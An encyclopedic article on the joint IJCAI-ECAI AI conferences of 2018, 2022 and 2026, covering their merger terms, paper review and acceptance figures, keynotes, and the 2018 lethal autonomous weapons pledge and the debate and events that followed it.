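# The joint IJCAI-ECAI conferences of Stockholm 2018 and Vienna 2022

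## How IJCAI and ECAI came to merge, and on what terms

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) and the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) are long-running conferences covering the whole of AI research. Researchers submit papers, reviewers choose a fraction of them, and the chosen papers are presented over about a week. In computer science, a paper in the proceedings of such a conference counts as a full publication. The organisations behind the two conferences held one joint event, IJCAI-ECAI, instead of two separate ones in Stockholm in July 2018, in Vienna in July 2022, and again in Bremen in August 2026.

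### The two conferences and their organisers

IJCAI is the name of both a conference and the organisation that runs it. The organisation describes itself as a non-profit corporation that began in California in 1969 and is headed by a Board of Trustees. *IJCAI 2026* (2026), a running report by the German Informatics Society (GI), places the first conference in Washington, D.C., in the same year. IJCAI co-sponsors each conference with the AI society or societies of the host country. The conference was held only in odd-numbered years until 2015.

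ECAI's starting date is less clear. According to EurAI's *History of ECAI*, the first conference called ECAI took place in Orsay, near Paris, in 1982, and a meeting there on 14 July of that year set up the European Coordinating Committee for Artificial Intelligence (ECCAI) to oversee the series. Two years later the organisers in Pisa called their conference the sixth, counting Orsay and four earlier meetings that AISB, a British AI society, had organised from 1974 onwards. Under that count, which is still used, ECAI began in Brighton in 1974. The numbering still causes errors. The call for papers for Vienna announced the 23rd ECAI, a number that Stockholm had already used, while EurAI lists Vienna as the 25th.

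ECCAI is a federation of national AI societies, which numbered 29 in 2012. Their representatives meet in a General Assembly, the association's highest authority (EurAI, *General Assembly*). In 2015 the assembly voted unanimously to change the name to the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI). The minutes (ECCAI, 2015) record that Michael Wooldridge, then chair, stressed that the association would remain an umbrella for the member societies but should take more of a lead in shaping European AI.

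### Two calendars collide

As long as IJCAI kept to odd years and ECAI to even ones, the two did not compete for the same year's papers or travel budgets. Many of the same people attended both, and ECCAI's assembly regularly met at IJCAI when there was no ECAI. At IJCAI in Barcelona in July 2011, ECCAI's chair, Gerhard Brewka, told the delegates about a meeting where the two bodies had discussed how they might cooperate if IJCAI decided to become yearly, according to the minutes of ECCAI (2011).

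By the next assembly, in Montpellier in August 2012, IJCAI had a plan to become yearly. ECCAI (2012) noted that a yearly IJCAI would come to Europe every four years. If ECAI kept its even years, some of those visits could put two general AI conferences in Europe in a single summer. The board concluded that cooperation was the most reasonable response. The four-year interval also explains the spacing of the joint editions in 2018, 2022 and 2026.

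| Period | IJCAI | ECAI | Years with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–2015 | odd years | even years | none |
| 2016–2022 | every year | even years | 2016 and 2020 apart; 2018 and 2022 joint |
| from 2023 | every year | every year | 2026 joint; 2023–2025 and 2027 apart |

IJCAI began meeting every year in 2016, and ECAI met separately that year in The Hague. The ECAI organisers set their paper deadline for 15 April, after IJCAI had announced its decisions. EurAI (2016) reported that authors whom IJCAI had rejected could send ECAI a revised paper with the IJCAI reviews and a letter of rebuttal. The arrangement was workable but unequal, because it made ECAI a second chance for those authors within the same year.

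IJCAI has also merged with other regional conferences. It listed its 2020 conference, planned for Yokohama, as joint with PRICAI, the Pacific Rim conference on AI.

### The 2:1 rule

Brewka and Jérôme Lang, a member of the ECCAI board, negotiated a draft agreement with IJCAI, and Brewka presented it in Montpellier. Based on an estimate that IJCAI was roughly twice as big as ECAI, the draft gave IJCAI two thirds and ECCAI one third of the decision-making, risks and benefits, including any surplus.

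Under this rule, if a joint conference had €90,000 left after paying its bills, for example, IJCAI would receive €60,000 and ECCAI €30,000. If it lost €60,000, IJCAI would cover €40,000 and ECCAI €20,000, about a tenth of the close to €200,000 that ECCAI had in the bank in 2012.

The ratio mattered to ECCAI because it relied on its conference for income. It had planned a loss of about €20,000 for 2011, a year without an ECAI, and expected to balance its books over two years. ECAI's results varied. ECCAI (2013) put the surplus from Montpellier at over €100,000. Prague in 2014 brought in €14,000 against a budgeted €30,000, and The Hague in 2016 roughly broke even. Under the 2:1 rule, a joint conference had to earn €42,000 for ECCAI to receive as much as it had from Prague, and more than €300,000 to match the whole surplus from Montpellier. In exchange, ECCAI was liable for only a third of any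 loss.

The minutes do not explain how decisions would be voted on under the 2:1 ratio. If each side voted as a bloc, IJCAI would win every time. The delegates' recorded doubts were about money. They asked how large IJCAI's surplus was, whether it might go up, and whether the financial model could lead to higher registration fees. Fees were a practical concern for ECCAI, which expected to charge €400 for early registration in Prague. Delegates also pointed out that the two bodies would need further agreements with the local organisers. The minutes record no answers to the delegates' questions.

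The assembly then voted to support the memorandum of understanding, with 28 in favour, none against and two abstentions. It made no recorded amendment, so ECCAI accepted the draft as Brewka presented it. Within a year the two bodies were jointly inviting bids to host the first merged conference. Neither body seems to have published a final text of the memorandum, so the 2012 minutes remain the best evidence for the terms. It is uncertain whether the same shares applied in 2018 and 2022.

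Measured by submissions, a one-third share had become generous to the European side by the time the first joint conference opened. ECAI received 633 submissions in 2016. IJCAI's *Preface* (2018) reports that Stockholm received 3,470, 37% more than IJCAI had received the year before, which implies about 2,530 for 2017, or four times ECAI's number. ECCAI did not record which measure of size the negotiators had used to set the ratio, and attendance may have given a different result.

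### What each side kept

IJCAI's *Call for Papers* for Vienna placed the conference under IJCAI rules and made the papers solely IJCAI publications, with IJCAI as copyright holder, so the 2:1 split did not extend to publication. Authors and reviewers had to follow IJCAI's conflict-of-interest policy, and IJCAI reserved the right to reject the papers of people who broke the rules or to ban them from a number of its future conferences. IOS Press publishes the proceedings of a stand-alone ECAI. ECCAI signed a new agreement with IOS Press in 2012, which also put complete proceedings back to 2000 online.

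Day-to-day control also followed IJCAI's model. According to IJCAI's *Future Conferences* page, a committee of five has sole charge of each conference: the conference chair, the program chair, the chair of local arrangements, and two standing IJCAI officers, the executive secretary and the secretary-treasurer. EurAI's president sat on the conference committee for the joint editions. In 2018 EurAI also had influence through the program chair, Jérôme Lang, who oversaw the choice of papers. He had negotiated the agreement for ECCAI and served on its board until 2016. Jeffrey Rosenschein was the conference chair that year, and Fredrik Heintz was the local chair.

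EurAI kept a visible presence in the programme through a speaker it sponsored, its own awards and, in Vienna, PAIS, its conference on applied AI systems, which had run alongside ECAI in The Hague. The awards needed little adjustment, because the winner of ECCAI's dissertation prize had already presented his thesis at IJCAI in Beijing in 2013. EurAI's assembly also met in Stockholm during the conference, on 18 July 2018.

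### Choosing a city

When ECAI is held separately from IJCAI, EurAI's member societies vote on the host city. For 2016, delegates in Montpellier heard presentations from three bidders and gave The Hague 13 votes, Trondheim 11 and Moscow 8. The Hague then beat Trondheim 21 to 11 in a run-off. Only a member society may bid, and EurAI's *Call for bids to host ECAI-2029* still excludes convention centres, tourist offices and professional conference organisers. Each bid must include a detailed budget and a draft agreement with the local organisers, and the EurAI board comments on it before the vote.

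A joint edition needs the approval of both bodies. In their call for 2018, published in ECCAI's *News*, IJCAI and ECCAI asked for draft proposals by 1 July 2013. Both would evaluate the drafts, a few finalists would write full proposals, and the final choice would come at ECAI in Prague in 2014. Freiburg, Nice, Rome, Stockholm and Thessaloniki submitted preliminary bids, and all five advanced to the second round. At the Prague assembly, ECCAI (2014) recorded Stockholm as the site but gave no vote count. The Swedish AI Society (SAIS) hosted the conference and, according to IJCAI's announcement on the conference website, sponsored it with IJCAI and EurAI. The conference was also part of the Federated AI Meeting (FAIM), a group of AI conferences held at one Stockholm venue in July 2018.

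IJCAI's website for its 2021 conference listed Bologna as the site of IJCAI-ECAI 2022, but the conference had moved to Vienna by the time the call for papers went out. Neither body's announcements give a reason for the move. EurAI's *ECAI Conferences* page lists two Austrian hosts, the Kurt Gödel Society and ZIF, an organisation that also supports IJCAI's secretariat. EurAI's *Welcome to the European Association for Artificial Intelligence* adds that the Austrian Society for Artificial Intelligence (ASAI) supported them. Bologna hosted a standalone ECAI in 2025.

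### ECAI becomes yearly after all

EurAI committed to a second merger before the first had taken place. In August 2017, in Melbourne, its assembly learned that ECAI 2022 would again be joint with IJCAI. A call for bids would go out at the end of the year, and decisions would follow in Stockholm. The delegates also discussed whether ECAI should become a yearly conference. EurAI (2017) records that they unanimously agreed this would not be worthwhile, but does not give their arguments.

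ECAI has met every year since 2023, when it was held in Kraków. EurAI's history of the conference records when it became annual but not why. Carles Sierra, then EurAI's president, visited Santiago de Compostela in 2023 to prepare ECAI 2024. In *ECAI, the most important Artificial Intelligence conference in Europe, will turn 50* (2023), an article by CiTIUS, the research centre that organised the 2024 edition, he explained the choice of city but not the move to annual meetings. The pandemic had forced ECAI 2020, planned for Santiago, online, and the assembly wanted the city to have the visitors it had missed.

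EurAI may have made ECAI yearly so that it could hold more conferences of its own, though this is an inference from the calendar. When ECAI took place every two years and every second edition was merged with IJCAI, EurAI had its own conference only once in four years (2016, 2020, 2024). A yearly ECAI gives it three in four, each with its own proceedings and no surplus to share with IJCAI. Demand may also have played a part. The online edition of 2020 drew more than 5,000 participants from 120 countries, compared with 646 registrations in The Hague in 2016. However, an online conference spares people the cost of travel, and the organisers of 2024 were planning for a little over 1,000.

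### Bremen 2026 and the years after

The joint arrangement continued after the change. IJCAI-ECAI 2026, the 35th IJCAI and the 29th ECAI, took place in Bremen from 15 to 21 August, with a local committee from the University of Bremen, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and the U Bremen Research Alliance. IJCAI (2026) reported that the organisers accepted 858 of 6,342 full submissions across the main, special, survey, journal and demonstration tracks. DFKI (2026) put the overall acceptance rate at 13.53%.

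Attendance is less certain. *Bremen Officially Confirmed as Host City for IJCAI-ECAI 2026* (idw, 2025) reports that the organisers expected 3,500 to 4,000 people. Shortly before the opening, they expected about 3,000. Their closing press release, which idw carried on 26 August 2026, mentions only "several thousand participants" from more than 40 countries.

The programme included a public panel on safe AI agents and a session in which a European Commission official explained how the EU's AI Act would work in practice. EurAI again presented its own prizes. One of its two Distinguished Service Awards went to Jérôme Lang, who had helped negotiate the merger fourteen years earlier.

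The two conferences will meet separately in 2027. At the closing session in Bremen, the organisers announced Athens for ECAI and Kyoto for IJCAI. IJCAI will run from 7 to 13 August, with a satellite event on Hengqin Island in China. ECAI will go to Helsinki in 2028, and IJCAI has named chairs for its own conferences in 2028 and 2029. The four-year interval would put a fourth joint edition in 2030, but the organisers did not announce one in Bremen.

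## Size, paper selection and speakers in Stockholm and Vienna

### Five conferences at one venue

The Federated AI Meeting (FAIM) in Stockholm brought IJCAI-ECAI together with four other conferences: the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the conference on Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems (AAMAS), the International Conference on Case-Based Reasoning (ICCBR) and the Symposium on Combinatorial Search (SoCS). FAIM ran from 10 to 19 July 2018, and IJCAI-ECAI took up the last seven days.

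The conferences in Stockholm worked together most closely on workshops. IJCAI-ECAI, AAMAS and ICML replaced their separate workshop programmes with a single one, held from 13 to 15 July. The organisers favoured proposals that would attract people from more than one conference, and they expected to merge similar ones because space was short. The workshops in the timetable (IJCAI, 2018) are numbered up to 66. They include a joint ICML and IJCAI workshop on computational biology and a three-day group of workshops on fairness, interpretability and explainability. Vienna had 32 workshops four years later.

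FAIM also had two joint speakers, Joyce Chai and Josh Tenenbaum. They spoke on the afternoon of Friday 13 July, the first day of the joint workshops and three days before the IJCAI-ECAI opening ceremony.

In *IJCAI 2018*, an editorial in the journal Informatica, Gams (2018) wrote that one fee covered entrance to all the events. The instructions for one workshop suggest that the fee covered less. The Joint Workshop on Machine Learning for Music (2018) told participants to register for the workshop track of ICML, IJCAI-ECAI or AAMAS, and linked to a separate page for each. Registering with any of the three therefore gave access to the joint workshops, but each conference ran its own registration. It is unclear whether a badge for one conference also gave access to the main sessions of the others, though Gams observed that several researchers attended more than one conference.

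The attendance figures for Stockholm mostly describe FAIM as a whole. Before the event, the organisers said in IJCAI's press release *World leading Artificial Intelligence researchers discuss future of AI* (2018) that they expected more than 5,000 people at IJCAI-ECAI "together with sister conferences". Gams put attendance across all the conferences at around 7,000. In *Quick Overview of the 27th International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI)*, danieltakeshi (2018), a researcher who presented a paper at IJCAI-ECAI, mentioned over 2,000 IJCAI registrants when complaining that the City Hall reception had room for only 1,200. This is one attendee's figure, not an official count, but it suggests that the FAIM totals are at least double the attendance of IJCAI-ECAI alone. A count of registrations for Vienna would not be quite comparable, because people could register and take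 part from home.

### How a paper got in

Stockholm reviewed papers in a single round. More than 97% of the 3,470 submissions received four reviews, according to IJCAI. Authors could comment on the reviews, and the reviewing team considered their comments when discussing the paper. The team had 2,992 people: 50 area chairs, 500 senior committee members, 2,037 ordinary members and 405 assistants. Four reviews for 97% of the papers is about 13,500 in total, or five to six for each ordinary member and assistant if they wrote them all.

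Two years later IJCAI received 5,147 submissions, and its program chair, Christian Bessiere, introduced a quick first screening called summary reject. Bessiere (2021) explained in *Lessons learned from Summary Reject phase* that senior committee members spent five to ten minutes on each paper and voted on whether it deserved a full review. Each paper went to seven or ten members, and an area chair then decided. Of the 4,734 papers he analysed, the area chairs marked 2,268 for rejection.

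To estimate how often the first round rejected papers that deserved acceptance, Bessiere picked 100 of the rejected papers at random and sent them through full review under different senior members and area chairs. Eight were accepted. At that rate, about 170 of the other 2,168 would have been accepted too, though a sample of 100 leaves a wide margin of error. Bessiere read the reviews of the eight and found that two looked like good papers the first round had missed, four were arguable, and two had been accepted although their reviewers had found serious weaknesses. The senior members' votes were a useful guide, since area chairs kept 24 papers in review that the senior members had voted to reject, and only one of them was accepted.

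In 2022 IJCAI based first-round decisions on what it called "two proper reviews" instead of quick votes. Authors submitted their papers by 14 January and learned on 18 February whether the papers had advanced. Rejected authors received the two reviews but could not reply to them. They also could not avoid a recorded rejection by withdrawing, because IJCAI counted any withdrawal after 15 February as one.

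IJCAI's call for papers described the threshold for this round in two ways. The list of novelties at the top required two sufficiently positive reviews for a paper to go on, while the detailed rules further down rejected a paper if it received two reviews that were not sufficiently positive. A paper with one good and one bad review would fail under the list but could continue under the detailed rules. The detailed rules probably applied, since IJCAI's *FAQ* repeats their wording twice and IJCAI used it again for its 2025 conference. This does not establish how the chairs treated papers with divided reviews in practice.

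The remaining papers went to further reviewers. Each was due at least three reviews, and most received four or more. From 16 to 18 March, authors could send a one-page reply answering the reviewers' questions and correcting factual errors. They could not add new experiments, and reviewers were not supposed to ask for any. Authors could also complain about an unethical or very thin review in a message that only the senior members and chairs could read. A senior member then led the discussion and wrote a summary with a recommendation, which an area chair checked. None of these people could see the authors' names, and the reviewers and senior members could not see each other's.

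Authors also had to declare whether another peer-reviewed conference had rejected the paper in the previous six months. If so, they attached the rejected version, its reviews and a letter explaining their changes. Reviewers saw these documents only after submitting their own assessments, so the earlier rejection could influence the discussion but not the initial score.

The form that IJCAI (2022) gave reviewers had nine grades, from "award quality" to "strong reject", and told them to use the two borderline grades sparingly. Reviewers also rated whether other researchers could reproduce the results. Authors completed a reproducibility checklist when they submitted, and reviewers chose one of three ratings:

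- "Convincing" meant that the key code, data or proofs were available, would be available on acceptance, or were missing for a good reason.
- "Credible" meant that some of this material was missing but an expert who had it could reproduce the main results from the description.
- "Irreproducible" meant that key details or resources were missing and the description was not enough.

Authors did not have to submit code, and the form did not require reviewers to rerun anything. Reviewers therefore rated how well a paper documented its work, which is easier to check than whether its results can be reproduced.

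IJCAI also tried to limit the number of papers and share out the reviewing. Each author could be named on at most eight main-track submissions. For each submission, the authors agreed as a group to review up to three papers if asked, unless they already served on the committee.

### More submissions, fewer places

Vienna accepted fewer main-track papers than Stockholm from a much larger pool. The Vienna figures come from the conference programme of IJCAI (2022).

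| Track | Stockholm 2018: submitted | Accepted | Vienna 2022: submitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 3,470 | 710 (20.5%) | 4,537 | 681 (15.0%) |
| Survey | 44 | 16 (36%) | 209 | 38 (18%) |
| Special: the evolution of the contours of AI | 26 | 6 (23%) | – | – |
| Special: AI for Good | – | – | 171 | 33 (19%) |
| Special: AI, the Arts and Creativity | – | – | 77 | 17 (22%) |

Main-track submissions rose by 31% from Stockholm to Vienna, while acceptances fell by 4%. At Stockholm's acceptance rate, Vienna would have accepted about 928 papers, 247 more than it did. The survey track, which was new in Stockholm, grew fastest. It received almost five times as many submissions in Vienna, and its acceptance rate halved.

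Space in the timetable may explain part of the drop in the main track. Stockholm gave every accepted paper a talk and a poster, and Vienna did the same for every paper with a presenter on site, although some of its talks lasted only six minutes. A larger share of weak submissions would have had the same effect. In Bessiere's data for 2020, the first round removed 48.9% of papers in machine learning, computer vision and language processing, the areas where submissions had grown most, compared with 28.3% in other areas. Of the papers that reached full review, 21.4% were accepted in those popular areas and 27.6% in the others. Bessiere concluded that the submissions themselves were weaker. The overall acceptance rate in Bremen was even lower than in Vienna.

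### Where Stockholm's papers came from

By Gams's count, 325 of the 710 papers in Stockholm (46%) came from China, up from 37% at IJCAI the year before. The EU, which still included the United Kingdom, had 129 papers (18%) and the United States 122 (17%). Singapore followed with 26, Australia with 23, Japan with 17 and Israel with 13. Within the EU, the United Kingdom had 37 papers, France 22, Italy 18 and Germany 15. Gams did not explain how he assigned papers whose authors worked in several countries. He noted that papers from elsewhere, particularly the United States, also had several Chinese authors.

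These numbers were awkward for a conference that also served as the European one. Gams asked researchers whether ECAI, at least, should limit papers from outside Europe to, for example, 50%. Several worried that some of the best non-European work would then go to other conferences. If only EU countries counted as European, a 50% limit would also have cut Stockholm's accepted papers from 710 to 258, with 129 from the EU and 129 from elsewhere.

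Gams blamed the low European share partly on research policy. In several European countries, national evaluations counted only journal articles, so a paper at IJCAI or ECAI did little for its author's career at home. He contrasted this with China, where publishing at major AI conferences helped researchers get good positions. Two sessions in Stockholm dealt with Europe's place in AI. Danieltakeshi heard a panel of seven Europeans call for more investment and for measures to stop researchers leaving for the United States.

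### Presenting in person in Vienna

IJCAI-ECAI 2022 was the first IJCAI held in person since the start of the pandemic. The organisers decided against live-streaming the talks because they could not guarantee the quality and thought hybrid sessions rarely worked well. An author or a substitute had to present each paper on site. Authors had to name any substitute by 2 May, over two months before the conference, and substitutes had to register in their own names.

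Authors who could not find a substitute had to accept what IJCAI called "very limited exposure". Their papers appeared only as recorded videos in the conference app, with a discussion forum and a suggested meeting time for each topic. This online part was meant for major sponsors and for people who could not travel because of their countries' Covid rules.

Researchers in China were probably the largest group affected by the rule. IJCAI scheduled the online meetings for 10 and 11 a.m. Vienna time and gave the local equivalent only for Beijing, where it was late afternoon. If China's share of papers was still close to that of 2018, the rule affected a large part of the programme, though IJCAI's documents do not break down the remote papers by country.

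Everyone who came had to wear an FFP2 mask at indoor sessions and show a certificate. IJCAI described this as a vaccination requirement, but proof of recovery from Covid since 30 January 2022 was also enough. The other options were:

- two doses of vaccine, with the second no earlier than 30 January 2022
- three doses, with the third no earlier than 30 July 2021
- an older recovery plus at least two doses, the last after 30 July 2021.

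These conditions were stricter than Austria's entry rules, since the country had lifted its Covid measures for travellers in March. For example, a researcher with two doses from autumn 2021, no booster and no past infection could fly to Vienna but not attend the conference.

### The keynote speakers

Each edition had eight keynotes, one of them sponsored by EurAI. The titles for Stockholm come from IJCAI (2018).

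| Stockholm 2018 | Vienna 2022 |
|---|---|
| Joyce Chai (FAIM): Language to Action | Gerhard Widmer: AI & Music |
| Josh Tenenbaum (FAIM): Building Machines that Learn and Think Like People | Tim Miller: Are the Inmates Still Running the Asylum? |
| Yann LeCun: Learning World Models | Pete Wurman: Training the World's Best Gran Turismo Racer |
| Danica Kragic: Interactive, Collaborative Robots | Jérôme Lang (EurAI): From AI to Social Choice |
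| Jean-François Bonnefon (EurAI): The Moral Machine Experiment | Sumit Gulwani: AI-Assisted Programming |
| Hector Geffner: Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence | Judea Pearl: What Is Causal Inference and Where Is Data Science Going? |
| Nicole Immorlica: Maximizing the Social Good | Mihaela van der Schaar: Panning for Insights in Medicine and Beyond |
| Max Tegmark: Intelligible Intelligence & Beneficial Intelligence | Ana Paiva: Engineering Sociality and Collaboration in AI Systems |

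Lang, the program chair in Stockholm, was EurAI's speaker in Vienna. Winners of IJCAI's awards also gave talks: Andrew Barto (whose lecture was a year late), Jitendra Malik, Milind Tambe and Stefano Ermon in Stockholm, and Stuart Russell, Michael Littman and Bo Li in Vienna.

A main theme in Stockholm, according to Gams, was how to make machines learn more as children do. Programs that learned from labelled examples needed far more of them than a person would, and those that learned by trial and error needed far too many trials. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, spoke on world models, which he called "the next step towards AI" in the title of his talk. A world model is a system's internal model of how things behave, which it can use to predict the result of an action before taking it. A child who has watched a few cups fall can predict what will happen if the next one is pushed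 off the table. A machine with a good world model could make similar predictions and would need fewer real trials.

Geffner, who works on automated planning, compared model-free and model-based methods. A model-free system learns from experience which action to take in each situation, while a model-based system computes a plan from a description of the available actions and their effects. Model-free methods act quickly but tend to adapt poorly when the goal changes. Model-based methods adapt more easily but need an accurate model and enough computing time to use it. According to dblp's *27th IJCAI 2018* (2018), the proceedings contain papers by Geffner, Chai and Kragic under the titles of their talks. Geffner's paper is eight pages long.

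Pearl spoke in Vienna about causal inference, which concerns what happens when someone intervenes in a situation instead of just observing it. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down does not make it rain. A program that has learned only the correlation between barometer readings and weather cannot tell the two cases apart. To do that, it also needs an experiment or assumptions about what causes what, which limits what data science can achieve by collecting more records of the same kind.

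Wurman, of Sony AI, spoke about an agent trained to race in the video game Gran Turismo. Such agents use reinforcement learning, in which the program drives, receives a numerical reward for good results such as fast progress, and gradually favours the actions that earn more. A game suits this method because the agent can crash thousands of times without doing any damage. That isn't possible on a real road, which is one reason the large number of trials that Gams mentioned matters outside games.

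Both conferences also put a machine on stage with a human performer. In Stockholm, a small Nao robot danced with a human partner at the opening. Danieltakeshi found the dance entertaining and wondered how the robot moved so dexterously. Gams explained that it was following a fixed sequence, and reported that many participants objected that the dance involved no AI. In Vienna, Widmer's opening keynote included a piano performance by a human and a machine together.

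### A panel on overloaded peer review

On 28 July 2022 the Vienna conference held a panel on the strain that rising submissions put on large AI conferences. EurAI's president, Carles Sierra, moderated. The four panellists were Bessiere, IJCAI's program chair in 2020; Maria Gini, its conference chair in 2021; Luc De Raedt, program chair in Vienna; and Peter Stone, who was to be conference chair in 2023.

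The organisers asked the panel how conferences could handle thousands of submissions and still ensure good reviews, and whether rejecting papers early was a good solution. Bessiere's experiment offers some support for early rejection, since it cut the number of full reviews by about half and excluded few papers that he considered good. He had also raised the possibility of limiting early rejection to machine learning, vision and language processing, where submissions exceeded what reviewers could handle. Other fields would then keep full review for every paper, but the conference would treat authors differently according to their subject.

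The panel also considered whether researchers should publish in journals first and then present the work at conferences. IJCAI already did this on a small scale through its journal track, which let authors present articles from two leading AI journals. Moving more papers to journals would spread reviewing over the year instead of concentrating it before a few deadlines, but journals would need to find the reviewers. The change would also suit researchers in the countries Gams had described, where only journal articles counted.

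## Ethics, safety and weapons policy in Stockholm

### The autonomous weapons pledge

On 18 July 2018, the third day of the main programme, Max Tegmark announced a pledge by companies and researchers to have nothing to do with lethal autonomous weapons. Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, is president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the pledge. Kumar (2018), in *FLI July, 2018 Newsletter*, wrote that Tegmark announced it in a talk at the conference. Meyer (2018), in *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone*, covered the pledge at about 12:30 Stockholm time, before Tegmark's keynote, "Intelligible Intelligence & Beneficial Intelligence", began at 14:00.

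The signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons, and called on governments to pass laws against them. Conn's (2018) launch statement, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, defined them as weapons that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. This covered, for example, a drone sent to search a district and kill anyone it classified as a fighter. It excluded drones under human control, such as those whose operator approves each strike, and systems that only defend against other weapons.

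Campaigners had used IJCAI conferences for this purpose before. In Buenos Aires in 2015, AI and robotics researchers released an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In Melbourne in 2017, the founders of more than 100 robotics and AI companies released a letter urging the United Nations to act. The 2018 pledge also called on governments to act, but its signatories made commitments of their own as well.

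At launch, Conn counted over 160 organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries. Kumar put the totals at over 220 and 2,800 by early August. DeepMind and its three founders signed, as did Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. EurAI and the Swedish AI Society, two of the conference's three sponsors, also signed. IJCAI, the third, hosted the launch but apparently did not sign, since it does not appear among the organisations in the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*. Individual signatories with roles in the joint conferences included Andrew Barto, who gave an award lecture in Stockholm, and Luc De Raedt, later the program chair in Vienna.

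### Objections to the pledge

One criticism was that the signatories had not understood modern weapons. *Think Before You Pledge Not to Build Military AI* (Defense One, 2018) asked what counts as autonomous. The Tomahawk cruise missile had for years guided itself to its target by matching images. A newer missile might look for children near the target and abort the attack if it found any, in effect deciding whether to kill. The article also described the months-long battle for Mosul, where artillery and large bombs destroyed much of the city, and argued that a swarm of small armed drones searching buildings for armed men might have done less damage. Such drones would sometimes attack the wrong people, but the article said they should be judged on their net value, like self-driving cars.

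Under FLI's definition, the pledge covers the swarm, because the drones choose whom to kill, but not the missile, because a person has already chosen its target and the software can only call off the attack. The definition is less helpful for weapons between these two, such as one whose operator approves an area and a type of target but no particular person.

Defense One compared weapons within one battle, while the signatories worried about what would happen once many groups had autonomous weapons. They argued that these weapons would make killing easier, less risky and harder to trace, and could set off an arms race. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who signed, told Gizmodo at the launch that military powers developing them might end up handing power to "non-state actors and fringe groups". The Mosul example does not refute the signatories' argument, because drones could do less damage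 than artillery there and still pose these dangers.

Others thought the pledge addressed the wrong danger. In Futurism's *Leaders Who Pledged Not To Build Autonomous Killing Machines*, the journalist Dan Robitzki cited Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute, who had warned that AI could be used to attack the networks a country depends on. The WannaCry virus had already disrupted Britain's National Health Service without any AI. The pledge leaves out cyberattacks, and the signatories' case for it doesn't address them. Robitzki also pointed out that the US Department of Defense, which had just set up a centre to speed up its use of AI, had not signed.

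The Outline pointed out that FLI could not punish anyone who broke the pledge, so a company tempted by a large military contract risked only bad publicity. There was some evidence in 2018 that publicity could work. Earlier that year, dozens of researchers had boycotted KAIST, a South Korean university, over its reported work with a defence firm. KAIST responded by promising not to research autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". At Google, some 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage, and the company did not renew it.

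### What signatories and governments did next

Publicity had less effect later. In June 2018 Google published principles that ruled out using its AI for weapons. Fortune (2025) reported that the company removed that commitment in February 2025. In a blog post explaining the new principles, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and a colleague argued that democracies should lead in AI development. In *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on military artificial intelligence*, Olson pointed out that Hassabis had signed the 2018 pledge. The change removed a company rule that would have helped him keep the pledge, though it did not by itself break it.

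In April 2026 Google announced a contract that lets the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on BBC interviews, says the contract permits any lawful government purpose but rules out autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. This is close to the pledge's wording, but someone has to decide what oversight is appropriate. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no veto over the Pentagon's uses and to know little about them. If he is right, DeepMind cannot tell whether it is keeping its promise. Google replied that it reviews such contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI principles.

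At least two other employees left over military work. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, described his attempts to stop the deal from inside in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, stopped working the day after the announcement and resigned in October, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

Musk's SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI entered a Pentagon contest for voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). Tangermann reports in *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms* that the prize is $100 million and, citing Bloomberg, that the drones are not only for reconnaissance. Musk signed the pledge as an individual, and SpaceX is not on FLI's list. Whether the project would break his promise depends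 on whether a person approves each target.

The signatories hoped to encourage an international agreement, but governments have not reached one. Governments discuss the weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any single country can block a decision. Talks in December 2021 ended without agreement. Fortune (2021) quoted a campaigner who wanted the roughly 60 countries that favour a ban to move to a forum without such a veto.

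A week of UN talks on AI weapons in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a decision to continue for two more years. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiations on binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so the countries agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is undecided. Tegmark complained that they had settled for talking about the issue for a fourteenth year.

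### The Moral Machine experiment

The day before Tegmark's announcement, Jean-François Bonnefon gave the EurAI-sponsored keynote. Bonnefon, who studies moral decisions at the Toulouse School of Economics, spoke about a website that asked people whom a self-driving car should save when it cannot save everyone. He and his colleagues published the results in *Nature* that October as "The Moral Machine experiment" (Awad et al., 2018).

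Each visitor to the site saw 13 accidents with two possible outcomes and chose between them. In a typical case, a car with failed brakes could continue and kill three elderly pedestrians, or swerve into a barrier and kill its three young passengers. The scenarios varied nine factors:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- men or women
- fit or less fit people
- higher or lower social status
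- passengers or pedestrians
- pedestrians crossing legally or illegally
- staying on course or swerving.

Because the site generated scenarios at random, the researchers could estimate how much each factor changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over everything else in the scene. They collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, equivalent to about three million complete sessions.

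The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents also tended to spare people crossing legally and to favor people of higher status, such as executives over the homeless. They only slightly preferred staying on course to swerving.

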